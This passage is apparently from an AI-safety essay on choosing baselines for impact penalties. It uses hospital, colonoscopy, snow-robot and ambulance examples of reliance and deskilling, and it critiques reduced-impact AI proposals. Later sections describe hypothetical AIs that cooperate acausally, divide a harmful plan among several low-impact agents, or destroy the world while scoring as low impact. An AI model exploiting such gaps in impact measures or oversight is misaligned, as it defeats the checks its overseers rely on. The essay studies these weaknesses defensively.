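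The verdicts conflict for any agent that catches between 61 and 89 patients. The range is this wide because the presence effect is −30. If the nurses relied on the agent less and still caught 85 patients when it was idle, the verdicts would conflict only for agents that caught between 86 and 89. The conflict can also run the other way when the presence effect is good. For example, an unplugged security camera may deter thieves, so a camera that works badly could be worse than an unplugged one but better than none.

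The table also has two rows for an idle agent, with different results. If the nurses know that the agent is idle, the presence effect is zero, so the activity effects equal the total effects, +6 and −12. "The agent did nothing" therefore describes a single world only if we also specify what the staff believed. Most formal definitions don't require this. They specify the agent's actions and apply N to a starting state, and whoever writes the model decides whether that state includes the nurses' beliefs. Marklund and colleagues assigned one value to both an idle agent and no agent. Here they would have to choose between 60 and 90, and 60 would be wrong for the hospital before it had an agent.

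*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* compares an agent's performance with what would happen if no agent were deployed. By this standard, the good agent is beneficial, the faulty agent is detrimental, and the idle agent that staff believe is watching is even more detrimental.

The equation works for counts and other scores that keep their sign. An impact penalty usually measures only the size of a difference, and sizes don't add up in this way. If the deviation measure is the difference in the number of patients caught, the good agent is 36 away from the idle world, and the idle world is 30 away from the absent one. Given only those two distances, the good agent could be anywhere from 6 to 66 away from the absent world. The true figure is 6, because the activity made up for the harm of the presence, but working that out requires the signs. A designer who has computed an agent's impact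 against idleness therefore cannot get its impact against absence by adding a correction for its presence.

Totals can also hide who gains and who loses. The good agent misses four patients and the staff would miss ten without an agent, so the total effect is +6 whichever patients they are. If the four are among the ten, six patients gain and nobody loses. If the four are instead people whose vital signs looked normal to the machine but whom an attentive nurse would have noticed, ten patients gain and four lose.

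### What a sealed box can hide

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted their sealed box to keep the AI's mere existence from counting as impact. The box works because nobody can find out whether the AI has started, so investors, journalists and rival engineers behave the same way in either case. It may also stop people from pressing the button again after a failed start, since they cannot see the failure.

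The box therefore removes the part of the presence effect that comes from people learning that the AI is on, but not the part that comes from people assuming it is. In Armstrong and Levinstein's set-up, the signal almost always gets through, so anyone who knows this will assume that the AI is running.

Suppose the hospital seals its monitoring agent in the same way, so that the nurses cannot tell whether it is active and assume that it is. They catch 60 patients whether the agent is idle or the start signal failed, because in both cases they are waiting for alarms. Sealing the agent reduces the presence effect to zero, as intended, but only by making the outcome with a failed signal as bad as the outcome with an idle agent. It helps no patients, and the presence effect is still −30 compared with a hospital that never bought the system.

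An announcement would work better here than a box. If the hospital told the nurses that the agent was idle, they would keep making their rounds, and the 30 patients would be safe. But an announcement tells people whether the AI is active, which Armstrong and Levinstein's box is meant to hide. Hiding this makes sense if the aim is to stop people from reacting to the AI's existence, but it is dangerous when people rely on the AI.

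The box takes up the same space whether or not the AI inside it is running, so that part of the AI's physical effect cancels out. But the box doesn't remove the effect of an idle agent that holds a control. If the car's computer were sealed in steel, the car would still leave the road at the bend when the agent did nothing.

The secrecy is also hard to keep up if the AI is meant to be useful. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, nobody watches the AIs, and after an hour an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box, including any paperclip the disciple has made. A reader objected that people would still find out whether the paperclip had been built, and that this might encourage more AI research. The reply was that nobody would be observing, and that how to get useful work out of the AI was a matter for later.

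For the hospital it can't wait, because a monitoring agent is useful only if somebody hears its alarms. The nurses learn from the first alarm that the agent is on. A long silence can also affect what they believe, because about two patients deteriorate in an average week, and a nurse who has found several of them without any warning will start to wonder whether the agent is working.

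## How does reliance on an agent change what happens when it does nothing?

Reliance covers everything people change because they expect an agent to act. The nurses in the hospital example could return to their usual rounds once they knew the monitoring agent was idle. They couldn't have done so if the hospital had cut the night shift, or if they had forgotten how to recognise early signs of trouble.

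Reliance on an agent changes what happens when it does nothing in two ways. First, people who mistakenly think the agent is working make less effort than they otherwise would. This effect ends when they learn that it isn't working. Second, people who rely on the agent give up skill, staff or equipment that they would need to do the work themselves. This effect continues even after everybody knows that the agent has stopped.

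Suppose a ship's alarm for nearby vessels has stopped working. If the lookout isn't watching because he thinks the alarm is on, the bridge can solve the problem by calling him. But if the company dismissed the lookout last year, even a captain who knows the alarm is dead has nobody to send on deck.

In the idle-agent baseline, the alarm has been silent for its whole year on the ship. The lookout may still be reading instead of watching, since people hope for silence from an alarm, and the company may have dismissed him for the same reason. But nobody has lost skill by getting used to hearing the alarm. In the stepwise inaction baseline, the alarm worked until a moment ago. The crew have good reason to trust it and may have gone years without practice, so both mechanisms can have their full effect. The never-deployed baseline contains neither mechanism, unless people started relying on the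 agent before it arrived, as the county did when it didn't replace its two retired dispatchers.

### A robot that misses five defects

Laboratory experiments can quickly test whether people lower their effort. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, analysed the results of 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred, and each student used a mouse to bring one small part at a time into focus. This let the experimenters record how much of each picture a student uncovered and how long it took.

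About half of the students worked alone. The others received pictures that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected already, with red marks around the defects. Panda only pretended to inspect them, and the experimenters supplied the marks. The marks were complete and correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter, five of the 24 defects had no mark. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, compared with 3.30 for students working with the robot.

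For those five defects, the robot did nothing while its partners had good reason to think it was doing its job. Comparing a robot that is present but idle with one that is absent gives a presence effect of about −0.9 defects out of five, because the robot's partners were worse at catching what it missed. The robot's total effect was still large and positive. It marked 91 of the 96 defects in the whole experiment, so if the students left its marks alone, each pair found about 94, compared with about 77 for somebody working alone.

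This evidence bears more on the stepwise baseline than on the idle-agent baseline. Before its first miss, the robot had been right at least 72 times in a row. If it had marked nothing since the first board, the students would soon have realized that they had to work without its help.

It is harder to say whether the students with the robot made less effort. Both groups uncovered roughly 90 per cent of each picture, sped up from about 19 seconds a picture to about 11, and gave similar answers when asked how hard they had tried. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot looked at the defects without taking them in, as pilots sometimes look at a display without noticing that the autopilot is in the wrong mode. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure attention. The students also got no feedback during the task, so the experiment can't show how quickly they would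 have recovered if told that the robot was missing defects.

The statistical evidence is also weak. The paper reports a p-value of 0.029, the probability of a difference at least this large if the robot had no effect. But the test statistic reported with it, Z = −1.83, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.067 on an ordinary two-sided test. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the finding is best treated as an early result.

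Follow-up work has replaced the robot with human partners. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets in a task modelled on reading mammograms. When the second person in a pair could see the first person's marks, the second spent less time searching than the first but found about as many targets. When the marks were hidden, neither showed any sign of slacking. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

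Cymek also describes an older experiment in which people proofread a document that someone else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors, but only if the first checker was highly reliable. Effort therefore seems to depend on what people believe about the previous checker, as the mistaken-belief mechanism requires.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports an experiment in which people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person working alone. The loss disappeared when people expected feedback on their individual performance. They must have been holding back effort, because the promise of feedback wouldn't restore a forgotten skill. It is less certain that the same happens with AI partners. In *Idle Minds* (2025), a series of experiments with teams of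 people and AI, the amount of slacking varied with how present the AI seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge.

### Doctors with the software switched off

Experiments that last an hour or two can't show much about lost capacity, which takes longer to develop. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Several companies sell software that marks suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves.

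In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience performed the examinations.

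| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The main result is a fall from 28.4 per cent before the software was introduced to 22.4 per cent when it was withdrawn, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The software was withdrawn only for the day, since the same doctors went on using it on other days. The table also gives the result with the software in use, which was 2.9 points better than when it was withdrawn and 3.1 points worse than before it was introduced. The 3.1-point difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

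These numbers seem to put the software in the same position as the faulty agent in the hospital example, better than the same software switched off but worse than no software at all. But the second comparison uses the autumn of 2021 as a starting-state baseline, rather than the following winter without the software, so it counts every change since then against the software, whatever caused it.

The number of examinations rose that winter from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that a heavier workload might have tired or hurried the doctors. He added that hospitals often reorganise their work when they bring in new technology, a change the study didn't measure.

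The workload objection is weaker than it looks, because the doctors may have been no busier in total. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the rise to Poland suspending its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed appointments for patients on the waiting list, and the study didn't count screening examinations. But the suspension could also have changed which patients came in. Patients examined without the software after its arrival were slightly younger than those examined before it, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so these two differences would have opposite effects on how many were found. Adjusting for age and sex hardly altered the estimate, but the study couldn't adjust for differences the centres didn't record, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a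 third of the patients.

Chance may also account for some of the fall. The centre with the highest rate before the software was introduced, 39.7 per cent, had one of the largest drops, about 12 points. A centre with an unusually high rate in the autumn will tend to have a lower one in the winter, with or without the software. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but these are too rare for the comparison to be precise.

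If the software did cause the fall, mistaken belief is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors could tell from the marks on the screen when it was on. Lost skill isn't an obvious explanation either. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and wondered whether the doctors had changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when the software was helping. A doctor who has got used to waiting for a box to appear might go on waiting when the software is off. Such a habit persists even after any mistaken belief is corrected, so it counts as lost capacity, but a few days' practice might cure it, which would be easier than replacing a dismissed lookout.

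(The same paper mentions a mammography experiment that fits mistaken belief better. Doctors there detected less when they merely expected computer help.)

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study. They separate automation bias, in which a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion at the bedside, from skill reallocation, in which clinicians gradually practise one part of the job less and shift their attention elsewhere. They don't consider reallocation harmful in itself, since a doctor who spends less time scanning each frame might spend more on reaching the blind spots. They think it becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to maintain the skills people need when the software is missing or wrong.

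They advise scheduling regular work with the software off, and auditing performance with and without it separately. The practice sessions would directly address lost capacity. The audit, however, would yield only the 25.3 and 22.4 per cent in the table, and a manager who saw only those figures would conclude that the software was helping. The hospital would also need its figures from before the software arrived to notice a loss.

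The same problem affects clinical trials. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which software raised detection by 8.1 points. Such trials compare examinations done with the software to examinations done without it. If doctors in the unaided group have already come to rely on the software, their detection rate is lower than it would have been if their hospital had never bought it, and the trial exaggerates the benefit of buying it. It is unknown how far this happened in any of the 20 trials. In their reply to van de Sande and other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their own study as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials that pay close attention to control conditions and the effects of time.

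### Removing the software for good

Two other studies looked for the same decline and didn't find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

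| Doctors | Before | In use | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The design allows performance after the agent was withdrawn to be compared with performance while it was in use and with performance before it was introduced. Neither group changed significantly between the period before the agent was introduced and the period after it was withdrawn. Of the six experienced doctors, three did worse after the withdrawal than before the introduction, and three did better.

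Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian ones had given it up. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors lost little when they stopped using the software because they had never relied on it. They gained nothing from it while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have disliked using it.

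The Norwegian study found no significant change, but its data are compatible with anything from a substantial loss to a small gain. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval on the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from about 28 per cent to 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a single centre in Japan that had the software in half of its examination rooms. The study analysed 4,712 examinations from 2021 to 2023, split equally between rooms with and without the software, after matching the two sets of patients. In the rooms without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change.

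This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loss appears only while the software is still in use, because in Japan it was in use throughout. But it does not settle the question. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and that improvement could hide a loss caused by the software. The Japanese study compares unaided work soon after the software arrived with unaided work later, all by doctors who had been exposed to it.

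### Why a fall after withdrawal isn't enough

Suppose a firm's programmers finish 100 tasks a week. The firm gives them a coding assistant, and they finish 130. A year later the supplier suspends the service, and they finish 110. Weekly output has fallen by 20 tasks, but it is still 10 higher than before the assistant came, perhaps because the programmers learned something from it.

If they finished 90 tasks instead, that still wouldn't show that the assistant had left them worse off. The firm's projects may have become harder during the year, so that without the assistant they would by now be finishing only 85. Or they may have lost a bad week to looking for a substitute, with output back at 100 by the end of the month. The fall from 130 is the activity effect with its sign reversed, and the original 100 is out of date, so the 90 should be compared with how many tasks the same people would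 be finishing this week if they had never had the assistant.

A comparison group is useful only if it fits the question. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. Comparing the output of Italian programmers with that of programmers in countries where ChatGPT remained available would account for factors such as public holidays and the time of year. But the foreign programmers still had the chatbot, so this would compare losing ChatGPT with keeping it. It could show how much people were getting from ChatGPT when Italy blocked it, but not whether either group would have been better off if it had never been released.

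The opposite mistake is to conclude from a steady or rising figure that nothing has been lost. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found growths in 31.9 per cent of examinations before the software was introduced and 36.3 per cent after its removal. But by the later examinations, on average about 17 months after the earlier ones, they had more experience and their patients were somewhat older. If similar trainees who never used the software would have reached 40 per cent by then, using it left these doctors' rate almost four points lower than it would otherwise have been, even though the rate rose. Using the software would have improved their rate if the other trainees had stayed at 32 per cent.

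When a trainee never acquires a skill, comparing them with their own past cannot detect the loss. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. The software improved adenoma detection while it was on, but the paper's priority question for future research is how it affects trainees' later work without it.

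### A group that never gets the system

The missing number has to come from people who were never given the system, measured at the same time as everybody else. An experimenter could divide a large set of clinics at random into four groups. One never gets the software. The other three use it for a year, after which one keeps it and one loses it openly. In the last group, the software stops marking anything and nobody tells the doctors. The detection rates at that point might look like this (the figures are invented):

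| Group | Detection rate |
| --- | --- |
| Never given the software | 30% |
| Software still in use | 33% |
| Software withdrawn, doctors told | 27% |
| Software silently idle, doctors not told | 24% |

The total effect is 33 − 30 = +3 points, so the clinics are right to have the software. The activity effect is 33 − 24 = +9, and the presence effect is 24 − 30 = −6. The group that lost the software openly makes it possible to divide the presence effect between the two mechanisms:

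presence effect = mistaken belief + lost capacity

(idle − never given) = (idle − withdrawn openly) + (withdrawn openly − never given)

−6 = −3 + −3

Telling the doctors that the software is idle would recover three of the six points. Recovering the other three would require retraining, new staff, or time. Without data from the clinics that never had the software, an experimenter could still calculate the effect of the mistaken belief and the activity effect, but not the effect of the lost capacity or the total.

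The software in this experiment works for a year before it stops marking anything, so "idle" here resembles the stepwise baseline. Matching the idle-agent baseline would require a fifth group whose software never worked. This would hardly be worth doing for colonoscopy, because doctors would quickly report software that marked nothing in its first week.

The experimenter needs to assign whole clinics rather than individual doctors, because clinics decide how many people to employ and what equipment to keep. An experiment on individual doctors would miss losses of staff and equipment. All the groups should run over the same months, so that an event like the Polish screening suspension affects them alike. The clinics without the software must not be expecting it. If they know it is coming, they may put off hiring and training, and their figures will already include some effects of reliance.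 Measurements have to continue after the withdrawal, because a loss that disappears within a week probably came from habit, while one that persists for a year is more likely to be a loss of skill or staff.

The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a study needs about 820 examinations in each group. To detect a difference of three percentage points, such as 30 versus 27 per cent, it needs about 3,500 per group. In practice it needs more than this, because examinations by the same doctor resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number by different doctors.

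The silent group also raises an ethical problem, because its patients would be at risk without knowing it. An experimenter could avoid this by using recorded examinations in which the growths are already known. Watching a recording is easier than steering a camera, so the results might not carry over exactly to live examinations, but the circuit-board experiment used much the same method.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each participant works under both conditions in a random order. These would deal with many of the objections to the Polish study, but a doctor who has used the software can't go back to never having used it. Doctors who start without it provide the needed comparison only until they switch, after which everyone in the trial has used it. A crossover trial would therefore have to keep some doctors from switching, and doctors who have never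 used the software will be harder to find as more hospitals buy it.

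## What do people do when an expected agent never arrives?

The never-deployed baseline removes the agent but not necessarily people's expectation that it will arrive. Staff at a clinic that has never had the software may still be waiting for it, and people who expected an agent will respond in some way when it doesn't arrive.

People's reactions to a missing agent are a particular problem for Armstrong and Levinstein's definition, because its baseline is a world in which the start signal is lost in the gas it travels through, and they want the chance of that to be tiny. In a footnote, they predict that people will question the estimates that made the failure look almost impossible, and will probably try switching the AI on again.

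### Alarm and retry

People's reactions to an agent's failure to arrive can make its impact look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a county buys a program to dispatch its ambulances, and callers wait seven minutes if the program runs and twelve if nobody ever starts it. The start signal then fails, though the supplier had put the chance of that at one in a million. The managers stop trusting anything the supplier told them and shut down its mapping software too, which raises the average wait to 20 minutes. Compared with that world, the program saves 13 minutes per call instead of five, and the extra eight come from the managers' reaction. If a technician instead resends the signal ten minutes later, callers wait about seven minutes in both worlds, and the program appears to save nothing.

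The alarm may be reasonable. Suppose the managers had thought there was a one in 1,000 chance that the supplier got the design wrong, and that a wrong design would make the signal fail half the time. The probability that the design is wrong and the signal fails is then one in 2,000, while the probability that the design is sound and the signal fails is about one in a million. Once the signal has failed, the odds are about 500 to 1 that the design is wrong.

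People may react more drastically than this. *Inertial Updating* (2023) describes Ortoleva's model, in which a person has a threshold probability. After an event she thought more likely than the threshold, she revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, as in the calculation above. After any other event, she discards them and picks a new set, judging each candidate by how plausible it seemed beforehand and how well it predicts what happened. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (2022) notes that with a threshold of zero, only events she gave zero probability make her do this. A manager with a threshold of one in a thousand would discard her beliefs after a failure she gave a one-in-a-million chance.

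A retry is worse for the measure, because it hides harm as well as benefit. Let *q* be the chance that people try again, and suppose that the second attempt works and the delay makes no difference. The not-X world is then a mixture of worlds with the AI and worlds without it, and every gap that goes into the penalty R shrinks in the same proportion:

P(V | X) − P(V | not-X) = (1 − q) × [P(V | X) − P(V | AI stays off)]

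The AI that propped up the Shanghai market had an R of 0.20. If people would retry nine times in ten, its R falls to 0.02. A designer who knew *q* could correct for this by multiplying the penalty's weight by ten. But if people are certain to retry, R is zero for every AI, and no weight can correct for that.

### A gate that fails one time in a hundred

Armstrong and Levinstein cite a way to make the failure less surprising. The designer puts another gate, Y, in front of the gas, and Y blocks the signal 1 per cent of the time. If the signal gets past Y, the gas blocks it with a tiny probability ε. If the AI doesn't start, people can't tell which gate stopped the signal. The AI's baseline is still the rare failure in the gas.

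Y blocks the signal with probability 0.01. The gas can only block a signal that has already passed Y, so the probability of that is 0.99ε. Somebody who knows only that the AI hasn't started should therefore put the chance that Y was responsible at

P(not-Y | not-Y or not-X) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) = 1 / (1 + 99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε

If ε is one in a million, this is about 0.9999. So when the gas blocks the signal, people will be almost sure that Y was the cause, and will behave as they would after any failure that had a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening.

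The figure assumes that people believe the one-in-a-million probability. The managers who allowed for a bad design would put the chance that Y was responsible at about 95 per cent and the chance that the design is wrong at about 5 per cent. That is still far better than odds of 500 to 1.

People have to stay unaware of which gate failed, although the AI can know. They react to the AI not having started, which had a probability of just over 1 per cent. If an engineer opened the casing and found that the gas had caused the failure, they would again be facing a one-in-a-million event.

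They also need to have planned for the failure. A one-in-a-hundred chance of failure is high enough for the county to line up temporary dispatchers or take out insurance, and to commit in advance to leaving the program off. But the remedy makes this commitment harder to keep. The managers might inspect the machine after a one-in-a-million failure before trying again, but if they blame the failure on Y, they have little reason to think anything is wrong with the machine, and they have already paid for it. The commitment must also last as long as the comparison does. If the penalty depends on traces of the AI in fifty years, a restart after one year is nearly as bad as a restart after ten minutes.

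Y prevents the AI from starting one time in a hundred. This hardly matters if the AI makes paperclips, but if it has to aim a laser at a comet, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing the planet. The method is therefore unsuitable wherever a failed start would be a disaster.

An impact penalty may not need the gas once Y is there. The baseline event doesn't have to be rare, so the AI could use a failure at Y instead. The chance of a failed start would be practically the same, and nobody would have to keep a secret. The AI's estimates should also be more sensible, because a one-in-a-million failure would give it, like the managers, reason to suspect that it had misunderstood the equipment.

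### Ruling out a second attempt

For retries, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting a method from *Acausal trade barriers*, an online essay about how to stop AIs from cooperating when they have no contact with each other. In its example, an AI called Clippy scores points for paperclips and another called Stapley for staples. Clippy can make either one paperclip or ten staples, while Stapley can make either one staple or ten paperclips. Because they reason identically, each can infer that the other will make the same choice, so both do best by making ten items for the other.

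The essay breaks this arrangement by subtracting from each AI's score the score expected if that AI had never started. Stapley cannot know whether Clippy exists, so it would make the ten paperclips anyway, and Clippy's score for cooperating falls to 10 − 10 = 0. If each instead makes one item of its own kind, Clippy scores 1 − 0 = 1, so it no longer benefits from cooperating.

Subtraction alone doesn't account for retries. If Clippy makes one paperclip, and people would certainly restart it after a failure, the paperclip exists in both worlds and Clippy scores 1 − 1 = 0. The designer would have to change the condition from "the first attempt fails" to "every attempt fails", which is easy to specify if the signal has to pass a new gate at each attempt. But if each gate fails one time in a hundred, the chance of three failures in a row is one in a million, and people are as surprised as they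 were before anyone added Y.

A reader of the essay objected that referring to an event doesn't avoid having to define what makes an AI the same AI, as it was supposed to, because the event must still be the activation of this particular AI. The reply was that an event, such as a button press that fails to start the AI, is much easier to define than an identity. That is true when there is only one button, but it doesn't help if a colleague copies the program to another computer and presses the button there.

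### When another agent takes its place

A copy is the simplest substitute, but a later version or a competitor's product might do just as well. *Agents that Matter* (2026) measures how substitutes affect teams of AI programs working together on a task. Removing a program lowered the team's success in 91 per cent of the 80 cases. But for most of the programs, substituting another model, GPT-OSS-120B, changed little. A program that is valuable compared with its absence can therefore make almost no difference compared with its replacement.

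A substitute can also cause an impact measure to miss a catastrophe. Suppose every available AI would destroy the world, and if one failed to start, people would switch on another. The world would then be destroyed with or without any particular AI. If all destroyed worlds look much alike, each AI counts as low impact.

| | Substitute would be harmless | Substitute would destroy the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
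| This AI is harmless | Low impact | High impact |
| This AI destroys the world | High impact | Low impact |

The penalty doesn't help us choose between a world where all the AIs are harmless and one where all are destructive. It also penalizes a harmless AI that replaces a destructive one, because the harmless AI makes an enormous difference by leaving the world alone.

People could wait before trying a substitute, so that the two worlds have time to diverge. But suppose they wait three months, and both AIs would build a device that destroys the world four months after the first AI was due to start. The two worlds would look the same by the fifth month, and before the explosion they might differ only by a hidden device. The delay would be safe only if it outlasted the whole period that the penalty covers.

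They could also fall back on an AI made safe by a different method. Even if that method works, a low-impact AI could still be useful, because the safe alternative may be slow, expensive or bad at the job. The more serious problem is that if the method fails, the baseline is again a destroyed world. A county whose program fails to start can go back to human dispatchers instead of switching on another AI, but a competitor may start its own AI whatever the county has promised.

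In the discussion of *Reduced impact AI*, a reader asked what would happen if people needed a second AI within the fifty years. The answer was that a second AI causes no problem if it is independent of the first. If people run it because the first one worked, they should learn of that success only through the output that the penalty exempts. This is reasonable, but it doesn't cover a substitute that people start because the first AI didn't work.

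### A baseline without any of them

The most direct reply is to leave the whole class of similar agents out of the comparison:

R = max |P(V | X, no other AI) − P(V | not-X, no other AI)|

This gives the right answer when every AI is destructive. With no substitute, the world survives if this AI stays off, so destroying the world counts as high impact.

*Utility vs Probability* explains how to make an AI act on such an assumption without giving it false beliefs. Doubling the value it assigns to outcomes in worlds with a rival has the same effect on its choices as doubling the odds of a rival. Multiplying that value by zero makes it choose as if there were no rival, even if it thinks one is likely. But this works only if the AI can't influence whether the rival starts. If it can, it has a reason to stop the rival whenever worlds without one are worth more than zero. The essay solves this by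 adding a constant that makes both kinds of world equally valuable on average.

The drawback is that the AI ignores effects it has only in combination with others. Armstrong and Levinstein use this deliberately. They imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each of which has a low impact assuming the other is off. Alice supplies one coordinate for aiming a laser and Bob supplies the other. Each coordinate alone is harmless because the laser would miss, but together they save the planet.

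Two AIs can also do damage this way. Suppose each controls a reservoir on the same river and releases enough water to raise the river by 60 centimetres. The banks can hold a rise of 100 centimetres. If each AI assumes that the other is off, neither expects a flood, but together they cause one. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend making AIs indifferent to each other to protect against a series of low-impact AIs whose combined impact is large, though they call this a patch. Indifference may stop AIs from deliberately dividing up a plan, but it doesn't prevent an accidental flood like this one.

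A designer could instead compare the river when both AIs are running to the river when neither is. That would detect the flood, but it would attribute all of it to each AI, and also to a third AI that had released nothing.

An AI has particular trouble ignoring other AIs that it can see. If Alice and Bob were robots that met beside the laser, each would have to explain the other's movements while assuming that the other was off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

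Somebody also has to decide which agents belong to the class. If it includes only exact copies, next month's version will still be in the baseline, but if it includes every AI, the baseline is a world that nobody could bring about by leaving one machine off. Comparing against that world might show what the technology as a whole has done. But an owner deciding whether to start one AI needs to know what would happen if she didn't, including what competitors would do.

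One could also ask what caused the damage, even if it would have happened anyway. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two accounts of harm. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms someone if she would have been better off without it. On the causal account, it harms her if it is a cause of harm, so an AI that destroys the world is responsible even if a substitute would have done the same. But the paper's formula for causal harm still uses a baseline decision, and it is limited to cases where that decision had a harmless outcome. If the baseline is leaving the AI off, and that always leads to a substitute doing the same damage, there are no such cases and the designer has to find another baseline.

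### Cancelled, missing or never heard of

These reactions happen only if somebody expected the agent. If its makers tried to start it in secret, a failure affects others only through what the makers do next. If the makers announced the launch, people will respond to the failure, and their response will depend on whether anyone tells them about it.

Suppose a village council announces that a robot will clear snow from the paths of all 50 houses. On the first snowy morning, the robot clears 42 of them by eight o'clock. The figures for the mornings without it are invented:

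| The morning without the robot | Clear paths at eight | Effect of the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody had ever heard of a robot | 45 | −3 |
| The council announced it and cancelled it the day before | 38 | +4 |
| The council announced it, it failed to start, and nobody told the residents | 10 | +32 |

Nobody switches on a robot on any of these mornings, so all three could count as the never-deployed baseline. In the first, residents get up early and shovel as usual. In the second, after the cancellation, they try to do the same, but some have given away their shovels. In the third, they stay in bed, much as they would if the robot were idle in its shed.

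If the council had bought the robot in secret, only the first of these mornings would be possible, because nobody would have known to wait for it. A public cancellation also makes a substitute more likely, since a village that has just lost a promised robot has more reason to order another than a village that never wanted one. The figure of 38 also depends on how much notice residents get. They could all have bought new shovels with a month's warning, but if they had only an hour, most would have found out about the cancellation when they saw snow on their paths.

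## How does the date of deployment change the reference world?

In the snow-clearing example, the village had no working robot on any of the three mornings, but the residents behaved differently each time because of what they had heard beforehand. Every baseline depends on earlier events in this way, so someone has to choose a reference date, when the imagined world departs from the actual one. Everything that happened before that date is the same in both worlds and cancels out of the comparison, including anything people did because of the agent.

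Krakovna and colleagues write the date into their notation. A raised (0) marks the state that would follow if the agent had done nothing since the start, and a raised (t − 1) marks the state that would follow if it had done nothing since the step before. For any reference date *k* in between, the formula is

baseline after t steps = Mᵗ⁻ᵏ(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the actual state on the reference date, and M is either N, the matrix for an idle agent, or P∅, the matrix for no agent. The date and the choice between inaction and absence are therefore separate decisions. But if the date is after deployment, "absence" can only mean removing the agent.

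For the hospital with the monitoring agent, four dates are worth comparing:

| Reference date | What the baseline already contains |
| --- | --- |
| Before the announcement | Nothing that anyone did because of the agent |
| Switch-on | The purchase, the training, and any posts the hospital left vacant while it waited |
| The last completed task | All of that, plus the skill and staff lost since switch-on |
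| Just before the latest action | All of that, plus the agent's half-finished work and the nurses' current trust in it |

The measure does not count anything in the right-hand column. For example, if the agent silences an old bedside alarm to replace it with its own, a baseline that starts one second later already includes the silenced alarm.

Formal models usually can't use the earliest date, because they begin at the moment of deployment. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the reference world starts from the contemporary state, when the agent becomes available. Marklund and colleagues emphasise the benefits people have already created by then, such as a city that a human player has spent a long time building in Minecraft. But the starting state also includes anything people have neglected. If the player hears that an AI is coming and leaves a bridge half built for it, the reference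 world starts with a half-built bridge too, even though the AI never arrives there.

### One agent, three scores

As before, nurses who have never had an agent catch 90 of every 100 patients who deteriorate. Suppose the hospital installs an agent that later falls idle, and the managers tell everybody at once. If this happened after six months of use, the staff would catch 87, because some of them would be out of practice and the hospital would have stopped filling night posts. If it happened after twelve months, they would catch 84 (both figures are invented). Everybody knows the agent is idle, so the whole drop from 90 is lost capacity.

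At month twelve, the staff and the agent together catch 88.

| Reference date | Patients caught at month twelve in the baseline | Score of the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Month 0 | 90 | −2 |
| Month 6 | 87 | +1 |
| Month 12 | 84 | +4 |

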